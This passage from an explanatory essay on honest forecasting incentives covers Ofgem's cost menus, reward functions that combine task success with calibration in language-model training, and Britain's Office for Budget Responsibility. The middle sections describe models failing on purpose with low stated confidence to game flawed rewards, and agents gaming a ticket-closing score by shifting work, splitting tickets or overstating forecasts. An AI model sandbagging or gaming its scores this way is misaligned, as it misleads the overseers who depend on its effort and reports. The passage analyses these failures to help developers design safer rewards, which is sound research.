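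In the electricity case, Ofgem changed the payments after companies had submitted their forecasts. It had lowered its estimate of efficient costs so far that no company still subject to the menu would have earned an upfront reward, so it made the payments more generous, at a cost to customers of about £290m. British Gas appealed, arguing that the change came too late to improve the companies' plans. The CMA accepted that some adjustment was reasonable but found this one too large. Oxera's *Electricity distribution*, a consultancy summary, reports that the ruling reduced what the companies could recover by about £105m.

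Paying every company the same extra amount doesn't change which forecast earns a company the most. But the CMA noted that unexpected changes can affect whether companies believe the regulator's promises next time.

Ofgem's replacement scheme relies more on what the regulator can check. In 2019, Ofgem provisionally assumed that companies would keep 50% of savings on costs it could estimate independently and 15% of savings on other costs. It also decided to reward forecasts below an independent benchmark if they helped it set allowances, and to penalise poorly justified costs.

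An earlier draft would have imposed a fixed penalty on forecasts more than 4% above Ofgem's own figure. One company objected that anyone already expecting to exceed 4% would face no extra penalty for exaggerating heavily, and the final version had no such threshold. Ofgem was still addressing the problem in 2024, when its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision*, which covers the next round, included a chapter called "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives".

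### What would go wrong with an AI agent

Some of these difficulties should be smaller for an AI agent, because training on the average score makes it roughly neutral about risk and doesn't require it to understand the formula.

Training would need many attempts, though, because small misstatements reduce the bonus only slightly. With the rates b = 1, a = 0.6 and c = 1.6, the ticket agent earns an average of 96.1 points if it forecasts its 40th percentile and 95.2 if it forecasts 90 tickets. Luck alone shifts the weekly count by eight tickets on average, so a few weeks would not reveal the difference. A developer can simulate thousands of weeks, whereas Ofgem set its electricity allowances for eight years at a time.

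The rates used in training also have to match the ones used later. If the developer trains the agent with c = 1.6 and the manager then raises c to 4.6 to get a safer commitment, the agent may keep reporting its 40th percentile. Varying the rates during training, and telling the agent the rates each time, could help it learn to adjust its forecast to them. A manager who only describes the bonus in the agent's instructions is in a similar position to Ofgem, whose rewards went to companies and may never have reached the people writing the forecasts.

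The benchmark problem would recur if the manager used a tentative target, as the Soviet planners did, and set it after asking the agent how difficult the queue looked. With b = 1, the agent would gain ten points by persuading the manager to lower the tentative target by ten tickets, whatever target the agent then chose. The manager should base the tentative target on information the agent can't influence, or omit it and score the agent from zero.

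#### More than one week

The formula also gives the agent a reason to move work between weeks, even if the manager never raises its targets. Suppose it has promised 100 tickets and finds on Friday that it can close 110. If it closes all 110, then promises and closes 100 the following week, it earns 106 + 100 = 206 points. If it holds ten back, then promises and closes 110 the following week, it earns 100 + 110 = 210.

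Jensen's flat rate would pay the same either way. The manager could reduce the temptation by raising a towards b, but that would also reduce the fine for understating the forecast. Scoring the agent over a longer period would help with tickets it moves from one week to the next, though the agent could still move work across the end of the period.

#### A forecast with another use

If the manager also gives spare computing capacity to the agent with the highest forecast, an agent can still gain by overstating its forecast. Suppose the ticket agent needs to forecast 130 tickets to get capacity that would let it close 115 instead of 100. If it forecasts 130, it earns 130 − 1.6 × 15 = 106 points, compared with 100 for an honest forecast without the capacity.

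The manager could remove this gain by raising c above 2. But at c = 2.1, the agent would report roughly its 27th percentile in an ordinary week, a more cautious forecast than before. The value of c needed also depends on how much the capacity is worth to the agent, which the manager may not know.

#### What the score leaves out

Ofgem complained that its menu rewarded companies for their cost forecasts and spending but not for the quality of their plans. The ticket formula has a similar flaw because it rewards every ticket the agent marks as closed. An agent that splits one complaint into three tickets can promise the extra tickets and earn a full point for each.

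The formula also can't give an agent information it lacks, but it penalises overconfidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests, GPT-5.2-Codex forecast 70% success but solved 35 of the 100 tasks. Under these rates, a target of 70 would have earned it 70 − 1.6 × 35 = 14 points, while a target of 35 would have earned it 35. Training on this score would therefore lower its forecasts towards its real results, but would not reward lowering them past the 40th percentile.

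## Training a model on its success and its stated confidence

The Soviet bonus formula needs a quantity, such as the number of tickets closed. Many of an AI agent's tasks have only two outcomes, such as a program passing or failing its tests. For these tasks, researchers have trained language models on a single reward that depends on both whether the model succeeds and how accurately it states its chance of success.

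Developers usually train a model to reason by giving it one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) keeps the point for a correct answer but subtracts the Brier loss of the confidence the model states after answering.

### Why honest effort pays

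Let f be the stated confidence, p the true chance that the answer is right, and y the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

y − (f − y)².

A model that is right with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and one that is wrong with the same confidence loses 0.81. For any given answer, honest confidence earns the most, because the Brier score is proper. The expected Brier loss is then p(1 − p), so, like the lone forecaster who earned an extra point for success, the model expects

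p − p(1 − p) = p².

A better chance of success therefore always earns more, whereas under the Brier loss alone a model could gain by making failure certain.

One point for success is only just enough. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the Brier loss. An honest model now expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a question with p = 0.3, an honest attempt expects −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking: failing on purpose, with low stated confidence, because the reward pays more for that than for an honest attempt.

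Using the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score causes the same problem. The table shows the expected value of each reward for an honest model. A deliberate failure with zero confidence earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of success | Success minus Brier loss | Success minus twice the Brier loss | Success minus logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
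| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

If success earns one point and confidence is scored with the logarithmic loss, failing on purpose gives a model a higher expected score whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. A larger reward for success would help, but no reward is large enough for every question. A model with a 1% chance of success avoids an expected logarithmic loss of 0.056 by making failure certain, so success would have to earn at least 5.6 points to make trying worthwhile. At a 0.1% chance, it would have to earn 7.9 points, and the required reward keeps growing as the chance shrinks. With the Brier loss, one point is always enough, because a model with chance p of success avoids an expected loss of p(1 − p) by failing on purpose, which is never more than the p points it would expect to earn by trying.

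### One model or two

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

The researchers compared the result with a model trained only on correct answers, with and without a separate classifier. The classifier, a second model of the same size, read each answer and estimated the chance that it was right, but did not influence the answers. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

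| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for both | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and reduced the calibration error to 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the classifier. On the other datasets, the error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

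The classifier did better in mathematics. Both approaches had a calibration error of 0.10 there, but the classifier gave a right answer a higher confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the single model. The single model caught up when the researchers first showed it 500 examples of careful doubt about a solution, but its accuracy outside mathematics then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Much of that loss came from the model putting stray numbers in its answers, and one extra line of instructions brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

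So one model can do both jobs about as well as two, and it takes less compute to run. The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained only to answer correctly reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA just from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards of this kind are safe. In their framework, a correct answer with stated confidence f earns R(f), and a wrong one earns W(f). They require three properties:

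- R never falls as confidence rises, and W never rises.
- Whatever the chance of being right, stating that chance earns the most.
- When the stated confidence is honest, a better chance of being right never earns less.

Their theorem turns these into conditions that a developer can check. A reward has all three properties exactly when

R′(f)/(f − 1) = W′(f)/f

for every confidence between 0 and 1, this shared value is never positive, and R is at least as large as W at the lowest confidence. (R′ and W′ are the slopes of R and W.) If the shared value is always negative, honest confidence is the only way to earn the maximum. Paying for correct answers alone passes the weaker test, since the confidence then makes no difference.

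A model has no incentive to fail deliberately if a correct answer earns more reward than a wrong one at the lowest confidence. If a model succeeds with probability p and honestly reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is pR(p) + (1 − p)W(p), where R and W are the rewards for correct and wrong answers. When its chance of success rises slightly, the expected reward rises by R(p) − W(p) per unit of increase. The accompanying change in stated confidence has almost no effect, because honest confidence already maximizes the expected reward. Effort therefore raises the expected reward as long as R(p) is greater than W(p). Since R rises and W falls with confidence, the gap between them is narrowest at zero confidence, so a developer only has to check that R(0) is greater than W(0).

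If the Brier loss has weight k, a correct answer with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0. A wrong answer therefore can't earn more than a correct one as long as k is at most 1. With k = 2, a correct answer with zero confidence would earn −1, less than a wrong one. Damani and colleagues set k to 1.

Tan and colleagues also show that every safe reward is equivalent to a mixture of quizzes, each with its own threshold t. In each quiz, a right answer earns one point, passing earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. A model that states a confidence of 0.6 answers every quiz with t below 0.6 and passes on the rest. The developer can also add a fixed bonus for answering, as long as the bonus for a right answer is at least as large as the bonus for a wrong one.

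The choice of quizzes determines which mistakes are penalized most. Under the Brier loss, a model with a 50% chance of being right loses 0.04 points on average by stating either 70% or 30% instead of 50%. Under one alternative that Tan and colleagues tested, it loses 0.055 by stating 70% and 0.032 by stating 30%. Stating its true chance of success is still best, but a model that has to estimate that chance does better to guess low. Training with rewards of this kind generally produced less overconfident models. A manager could use one when unexpected failures do more harm than unexpected successes.

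### What flawed rewards do in training

Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with safe and unsafe rewards. They removed some of the passages from HotpotQA so that some questions were much harder than others, and the table shows the model's accuracy on this version.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
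| Success minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Success minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Success minus logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Compared with training on correct answers alone, doubling the Brier loss caused a relative drop in accuracy of 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned to give up on the questions it was least likely to get right. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The pattern could be hard to notice because a model's overall accuracy might still rise during training while it gives up on the hardest questions.

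Rewarding calibration alone reduced accuracy to 0.03% or less on all four datasets. Damani and colleagues also saw this happen to a model they had already trained to answer correctly. It began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the calibration reward only to the text after the answer, the model kept an accuracy of 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08. The reward could still change what the model said about its answer, but it no longer directly encouraged worse answers.

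An unsafe reward doesn't always do harm. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier loss left accuracy within half a percentage point of its usual level, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. On another set, accuracy fell from between 39% and 53% to almost zero. Damani and colleagues got similarly mixed results with the logarithmic loss. In a simple guessing game, the model always refused to answer, but on HotpotQA, accuracy was less than three percentage points lower than with the Brier loss.

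One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows. If the model almost never gives a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence, training has little to reinforce. Tan and colleagues left open when the problem appears, so a developer can't conclude from one successful run that a reward is safe.

A safe reward does not guarantee good results, because the theorem establishes only which behaviour earns the most reward, and training may not find that behaviour. The safe rewards mostly kept accuracy within a few points of training on correct answers alone, but the one that penalised overconfidence most heavily reduced accuracy on the second set of mathematics problems to between 23% and 33%.

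### Leaving a margin for correct answers

The reward of Damani and colleagues only just meets the conditions. On a question with a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.01 points on average and a deliberate failure earns 0, whereas a reward for correct answers alone would give the attempt an average of 0.1. Even a small penalty for trying can outweigh such a difference. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of completing a task, and the developer deducts 0.2 points for the computing time. If rewarded only for success, the agent would average 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 points by trying. Under the combined reward it would average 0.16 − 0.2 = −0.04, so it does better to give up at once and say so.

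In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found this weakness when they trained agents that search for information before answering. Such agents tend to be especially overconfident, perhaps because a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The combined reward lowered accuracy in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three datasets. They attribute the drop to the lack of a margin between rewards for correct and wrong answers, since the lowest reward for a correct answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one.

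One remedy is to give the Brier loss a weight of one third. An honest model then expects ⅔p + ⅓p², which is 0.07 points when the chance of success is 10%. Xuan and colleagues also designed a reward that pays

1 + a(1 − (1 − f)²) for a correct answer,

−bf² for a wrong one,

where a and b are positive weights. A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, with the calibration error in brackets.

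| Model | Correct answers only | Full Brier loss | One-third Brier loss | Reward with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% (0.528) | 22.3% (0.091) | 44.5% (0.307) | 45.5% (0.303) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% (0.363) | 65.2% (0.221) | 67.7% (0.281) | 69.3% (0.238) |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% (0.452) | 28.5% (0.115) | 44.2% (0.274) | 45.5% (0.272) |

The full Brier loss gave the lowest calibration errors, but that result is partly misleading. A wrong answer with zero confidence counts as perfectly calibrated, so a model that fails on purpose and reports zero confidence scores very well on calibration. Developers therefore need to check calibration and accuracy together.

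If a and b are equal, the reward with a margin is a scaled-up version of the other remedy, success minus a reduced Brier loss. When both are one half, it is one and a half times the version that gives the Brier loss a weight of one third. If a and b differ, the reward doesn't satisfy the equation in Tan and colleagues' theorem, and a model no longer maximizes its expected reward by stating its honest confidence. If a is twice b, for example, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 67%.

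*Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the calibration part of the reward small enough that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. The model gets 0.9 points for a correct answer and states its confidence from 1 to 10. It gains 0.1 points if it is right with a confidence above 5 or wrong with a confidence of 5 or less, and loses 0.1 otherwise. A correct answer therefore earns at least 0.7 points more than a wrong one.

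The original model also attempted each training question ten times. During training, the model earned an extra half point for solving a question that the original had failed all ten times, and lost half a point for failing one that the original had always solved. A model that deliberately failed questions it used to get right would therefore lose points.

With Llama-3.2-3B, another small open model, accuracy on held-out questions was 49.1% under Yang and colleagues' scheme, 43.3% under the reward of Damani and colleagues, and 13.1% under a reward for calibration alone. The more accurate schemes had larger calibration errors, at 0.142, 0.072 and 0.060 respectively. Without the half-point bonus and penalty, accuracy under Yang and colleagues' scheme was 47.3%, so the margin seems to account for most of the improvement. With a seven-billion-parameter model, their scheme gave almost the same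 accuracy as Damani and colleagues' reward and better calibration.

The weakness of this scheme is that it rewards stated confidence only for being on the correct side of 5. A model with a 60% chance of success gets the same reward for stating 6 as for stating 10. Yang and colleagues found that their model still used the middle of the scale more than one trained with the Brier loss did, but the reward does not ensure this.

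### Confidence at every step of a task

An agent on a long task may need to report how it is going before it finishes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes agents that stated, at every step, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. In training, the agents made six attempts at each task, and every stated confidence was scored against that attempt's final result.

Such a reward could easily become unsafe when a task has many steps. If a task has 30 steps and the developer adds up all their Brier losses, calibration has a weight of 30 and success a weight of 1. The agent could then expect a higher reward from failing on purpose unless its chance of success was above 97%. The paper's method avoids this by crediting each step with the final result and only its own calibration score.

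The main live test used Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks described in text. The untrained agent completed about 20% of them. Four versions of the calibration reward lowered the calibration error from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while the success rate stayed between 19% and 20%. Much of this improvement came from a fall in the agent's average confidence, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Because failed attempts last longer, only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always said 6% would have had almost no calibration error.

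The agents' confidence also became more useful. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents got better at recognising which tasks they would fail, often from the first step, but no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. A manager could therefore use an agent's confidence to decide which tasks to hand to a person, but has less reason to use it to stop one attempt and start another. In a set of text adventure games, agents trained in the same way got slightly better at comparing attempts over the first three steps.

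Tests on recorded attempts gave larger numbers that are harder to interpret. After training, the agent's confidence was higher at steps from successful attempts than at steps from failed ones 68%, 72% and 85% of the time in three environments, up from about half. But a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 79%, 86% and 80%. Long attempts usually fail, so late in a task an agent can seem to judge its chances well just from how long it has taken.

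### When the forecast comes before the work

In most of these experiments, the model answered first and then stated its confidence. The ticket agent has to forecast on Monday and do the work afterwards, so its forecast changes its incentives during the week. After a forecast of f, the combined reward is 1 − (1 − f)² for success and −f² for failure, a difference of 2f. An agent that forecast 60% gains 1.2 points by succeeding rather than failing, but one that forecast 5% gains only 0.1. If the second agent finds on Tuesday that the week is easier than it expected, it has little reason to take advantage of the easier week.

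If the Brier loss is doubled, success scores 4f − 1 points more than failure, where f is the agent's forecast probability of success. An agent that honestly forecast 20% would therefore score 0.2 points lower by succeeding than by failing. If the Brier loss is instead given a weight of one-third, success scores at least two-thirds of a point more than failure whatever the forecast, which is another reason to leave a margin.

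These guarantees also depend on each result being either right or wrong. Suppose the manager instead awards one point per closed ticket and subtracts the squared error of the forecast. If an agent's weekly count averages 100 tickets with a standard deviation of ten, an honest forecast has an average squared error of 100, so an agent that forecasts honestly and works all week scores zero on average. If it forecasts 80 and stops after closing 80 tickets, it scores about 79. Squared error in a count has no upper limit, so the manager would have to give it a very small weight.

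Even for yes-or-no results, the model learns to predict the grader's verdict, which may be wrong. If the manager's software counts every ticket marked closed, an accurate confidence is the chance that the agent will mark enough tickets closed, whether or not it solves the customers' problems.

All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A more capable model trained with an unsafe reward might learn deliberate failure sooner, or it might keep trying to succeed because of its earlier training. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

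During training, the experiments used the stated confidence only to compute the score. If a manager also uses it to set the standard for success, the agent again has a reason to understate its confidence. Suppose the ticket agent has a 60% chance of closing 100 tickets, so an honest forecast earns it 0.36 points on average. If the manager lowers the requirement to 80 tickets whenever the forecast is below 30%, the agent can state 29% and have a 95% chance of success. Its stated confidence is then far too low, but it earns 0.47 points on average.

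## Independent forecasters in public budgeting

The bonus formulas and training rewards described so far leave the forecast with whoever does the work and are meant to reward honest forecasts. Role separation instead gives the forecast to someone who gains nothing from the outcome. Governments have tried this with human forecasters. A finance ministry that forecasts growth and tax revenue also sets taxes and spending, and voters and lenders judge it on the deficit. Many countries have therefore set up independent bodies, often called fiscal councils, to make or check the forecasts.

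### Why finance ministries are optimistic

A company manager creates budget slack by understating a forecast that will become the target. A finance ministry usually faces a target that already exists, such as a rule that the deficit must stay below 3% of GDP. A pessimistic forecast would leave that rule unchanged and force the ministry to raise taxes or cut spending now, while an optimistic one lets it put off both.

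Suppose a country produces £3,000bn a year and collects 40% of that in tax. If the ministry overstates growth by half a percentage point a year, then by the third year it overstates GDP by about £45bn and revenue by about £18bn. It can plan to spend the £18bn and still forecast that it will meet the rule. By the time the shortfall appears, the ministers may have left office. Like the ticket agent that forecasts 130 to win computing capacity, they gain resources now and face little penalty when the forecast proves wrong.

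The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and its Implications* (2011). The table shows the average errors from NBER's summary of the paper, *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011).

| Years ahead | Budget balance overstated by | Growth overstated by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4% |
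| 2 | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8% |

In the United States and Britain, budget balance forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, about the size of the countries' average deficits. Both governments repeatedly forecast that the deficit would disappear, and it never did.

Frankel also found more optimism in countries with a budget rule, especially those under the euro area's deficit limits, and concluded that governments about to break a limit had changed their forecasts instead of their policies. That comparison is weak on its own, because countries with shaky finances may be more likely to adopt rules. Frankel and Schreger (2016) provide better evidence by comparing official and private forecasts. From 1999 to 2007, euro-area governments avoided forecasting deficits above the 3% limit, and their forecasts were wrong. Private forecasters, who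 had no limit to respect, did not show this bias.

### Whether independence removes the bias

Frankel's main exception is Chile, where independent panels of experts estimate the economy's long-run trends. Those estimates determine how much of a deficit counts as lasting and how much is due to a temporary downturn, so ministers can't declare a boom permanent. Chile's official forecasts were not overoptimistic, even in booms. The government ran surpluses during the expansion of 2002 to 2007 and could afford to spend more in the recession that followed.

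But Chile is only one case, and its government chose to create the panels. A government willing to give up control of its forecasts might have forecast honestly without them.

Comparing two forecasters of the same country avoids this problem. Jonung and Larch (2006), in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, argued that biased growth forecasts had helped to cause excessive deficits in some euro-area countries, and that an independent authority would forecast better than a finance ministry. The German government's forecasts were too high by 0.95 points on average, while the European Commission's forecasts for Germany were too high by 0.24, which could easily be chance. Martin (2013), commenting on the paper, accepted the result for Germany but thought the paper overstated the Commission's advantage elsewhere, and asked why it covered only four countries. The best-controlled comparison therefore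 clearly supports independent forecasting in one country. The Commission is also an outside body, so its record doesn't show how a national fiscal council would perform.

EU law now requires independent national bodies to make or endorse the macroeconomic forecasts behind each budget, according to EU IFIs (2021). This weakens the objection that only well-run countries have such bodies. However, most of these bodies were created in the early 2010s, so a comparison of forecasts from before and after they were created would also reflect the end of the financial crisis.

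Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, a submission from the Resolution Foundation think tank, cite studies finding that effective fiscal rules monitored by an independent body lower a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. They calculate that this saving, applied to the whole national debt, would be worth £37bn to £55bn a year to Britain. The estimate covers the rules and the monitoring together, so it doesn't show what independent forecasting contributes. The link may also not be causal, because countries that take debt seriously may be more likely both to adopt such arrangements and to borrow cheaply.

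### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

In 2010, Britain moved its official forecasts from the Treasury, its finance ministry, to the new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Two former heads of the OBR, Robert Chote and Richard Hughes, explained its work to MPs in February 2026, at a hearing transcribed in the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026).

Chote said the Treasury's growth forecasts before the financial crisis, which anyone could compare with other forecasts, had been only slightly high. Most of the optimism was in judgements that few people checked, particularly about how much corporation tax the financial sector would pay.

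The OBR forecasts the economy and the public finances five years ahead, normally twice a year, and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal rules. In the terms used for the ticket agent, Parliament is the principal, the Treasury is the actor and the OBR is the forecaster. The OBR never recommends policies, and the chancellor, who runs the Treasury, can reject its forecast. Curtice and colleagues count 35 independent fiscal bodies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and only those in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands produce their country's official forecast.

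#### How the OBR gets its information

Much of the detailed forecasting still happens inside government. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) describes the process for the October 2026 Budget. The OBR first forecasts inflation, unemployment, interest rates and other features of the economy. It then asks the departments that run each tax and benefit to work out the resulting revenue and spending. OBR staff question the officials about their methods and the latest data, and its three-member committee decides what to publish.

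The OBR has about 54 staff, while the Treasury has about 2,000. In Chote's time, the departments also supplied material for the forecast, using the equivalent of another 125 full-time people. Chote considered this a strength because the people who run a tax know it best.

The OBR has a legal right to see any government information it reasonably requires and to demand an explanation from whoever holds it, as the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) sets out. Chote said that councils which only check a ministry's forecast tend to have more trouble getting information than those which make the forecast themselves.

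### The record since 2010

Hughes told MPs that the OBR's forecasts had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's earlier ones for the first three years ahead, but worse for the fourth and fifth.

The forecasts also still tended to be too optimistic after people with no stake in the deficit took them over. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) acknowledged a tendency to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing. IFS, a research institute, finds that British borrowing has exceeded the median forecast three-quarters of the time since 1982–83, and lists the 2010s among the most optimistic periods.

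Some of the OBR's forecasting errors had nothing to do with incentives. The OBR repeatedly expected productivity to recover after the financial crisis, and Chote recalled cutting that forecast about four times. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors*, blame a forecasting model built in the 1970s. Hughes pointed to the pandemic and the energy crisis, and said forecasting had been easy in the 2000s, when growth hardly varied. Comparing the OBR's record with the Treasury's earlier one can't show how much independence helped, because the difficulty of forecasting also changed.

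The other large source of error was government spending. Parliament requires the OBR to forecast what will happen under current policy, whether or not anyone expects the policy to last. Hughes said that in recent years departmental spending accounted for the entire borrowing error in years four and five of its forecasts, because governments planned tight budgets for distant years and later raised them.

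Even short-range forecasts can have large errors. In March 2024 the OBR forecast borrowing of £87bn for 2024–25, but the government borrowed £152bn. According to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), tax receipts came in as expected but spending was higher. Inflation and interest rates stayed above the OBR's forecast, and a new government raised departmental budgets that autumn.

#### Plans that nobody intends to keep

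Fuel duty is the clearest case of a forecast that accurately reflects an unrealistic plan. Governments say they will raise the duty with inflation, but Chote told MPs that they never do. The OBR still has to count the revenue from the planned increase in its central forecast, though it also publishes what would happen without it. A chancellor can therefore make an honest forecast more favourable by announcing a tax rise for a later year and cancelling it when that year comes.

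Chote and Hughes disagreed somewhat about what the OBR should do. Chote thought that predicting how politicians will break their promises would drag the OBR into politics, and called the errors that result from not predicting this "a feature and not a bug". Hughes welcomed a recent change that lets the OBR replace the government's departmental spending plans with its own estimate of what current policy will cost. The change should reduce errors from unrealistic budgets, but it doesn't cover taxes such as fuel duty.

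### Dependence on the Treasury

A legal right to information is of limited use if the forecaster doesn't know what to ask for. *Chart of the week* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, recounts that before the March 2024 forecast the Treasury knew of about £10bn of pressure on departmental budgets and did not tell the OBR. Even if all of this became extra borrowing, it would account for less than a sixth of that year's £65bn error. But £10bn is more than some of the margins by which chancellors have met their fiscal rules.

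The Treasury also sets the OBR's budget. Curtice and colleagues call this a conflict of interest and would prefer Parliament to set it. Hughes said the money had always been sufficient, partly because he could have complained to MPs if it had not been. MPs can also veto the appointment or dismissal of the OBR's leaders.

A Treasury Committee report, described in WiredGov's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report*, found that Treasury officials had asked the OBR for more than factual corrections to a forecast document. The OBR accepted some of the changes, but none made a material difference.

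A government can also go ahead without a forecast. The 2022 "mini-budget" cut taxes by more than 1% of GDP without an OBR forecast. A later law, known as the fiscal lock, now requires an OBR assessment of changes that large.

In the weeks before the November 2025 Budget, newspapers carried selective accounts of the OBR's unpublished forecast, including claims that the forecast had improved at the last minute and that the OBR had colluded with the Treasury over which interest rates to use. Hughes denied both claims and sent MPs the actual sequence of figures. On 26 November, an OBR web publishing error let outsiders read the forecast before the chancellor had spoken, and Hughes resigned. The OBR published its next forecast on the Treasury's website in March 2026. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor to Hughes, and MPs approved the economist Jonathan Haskel in July.

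Curtice and colleagues suggest publishing the forecast before the government adds its new measures, as the Netherlands does. Ministers would then have nothing to leak selectively.

### Aiming at the forecast

A separate forecaster stops the actor from writing the forecast, but the actor can still shape policy around it. Britain's main fiscal rule requires the government's revenue to cover its day-to-day spending in 2029–30. Once that year is the third year of the forecast, the rule will apply to whichever year is third, so the target year will keep moving later. Governments also replace their rules often. Hughes said the average British rule had lasted 1.8 years over the past decade, and that none had survived long enough to be checked against results. Chancellors are therefore judged only on whether the forecast shows them meeting the rule.

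Headroom is the margin by which the forecast meets the rule. City AM's *OBR chair* reports that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, made £14bn of cuts in spring 2025 to meet the rules, and was left with headroom of £9.9bn. In October 2026, after a rise in energy prices, the OBR put headroom at £15bn, down more than £8bn, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026).

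Margins like these are a poor guide to whether the government will succeed. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of £50bn. Headroom of £15bn then gives a 62% chance of meeting the rule, and a 90% chance would require £64bn. A chancellor who wants to spend as much as the rule allows will aim for a narrow pass, so the chance of meeting the rule will be close to 50%.

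#### Choosing policies for their score

In 2022 the OBR explained how it would count policies' effects on growth. Hughes said the Treasury and other departments then overwhelmed it with proposals, most of which would raise GDP by far less than 0.1% after five years. The OBR had counted 19 measures before it decided to ignore any below that size, which left six. Hughes thought the effort would have been better spent on improving growth.

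The proposals were also one-sided. Chote could not remember the Treasury submitting any paper in ten years to say that an earlier policy was working less well than expected. An unbiased forecaster can still be too optimistic if the actor chooses which evidence it sees.

Care England's *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025), a summary of a House of Lords hearing, reports similar complaints from economists. One said chancellors prefer policies whose effects the OBR can measure to smaller or more innovative reforms, and treat an improved forecast as "money to spend". Another said officials spend too much time gaming the OBR's scoring.

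Critics disagree about whether the rule or chancellors are to blame for this. Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that a rule based on a five-year forecast makes policy follow the forecast's random swings. Because running costs are hard to cut quickly, investment absorbs most of the swings, and stop-start investment is wasteful. The Treasury Committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) blames chancellors for leaving such thin margins. Hughes and Chote agreed, noting that the forecast had affected policy much less when margins were larger. Both explanations can be true, since random swings matter only when the margin is small, and a rule judged on a single forecast gives chancellors a reason to keep it small.

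The committee recommended an additional ten-year forecast to show the benefits of investments with slow returns. The OBR would need the government to state its tax and spending policies for all ten years, a requirement that Chote said had put off an earlier chancellor. The government could also promise unlikely tax rises in the five extra years, but these wouldn't help it meet the fiscal rules, because the committee wants the rules to keep using the five-year forecast.

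## Separating forecasting from acting in AI systems

A developer can separate an AI forecaster from an actor more completely than Britain separated the Office for Budget Responsibility from the Treasury, because the developer decides what each learns from. The two can be parts of one network trained on different scores, or separate models that never communicate. The separation fails if either can still improve its score by influencing what the other does.

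### A forecast the actor cannot lower

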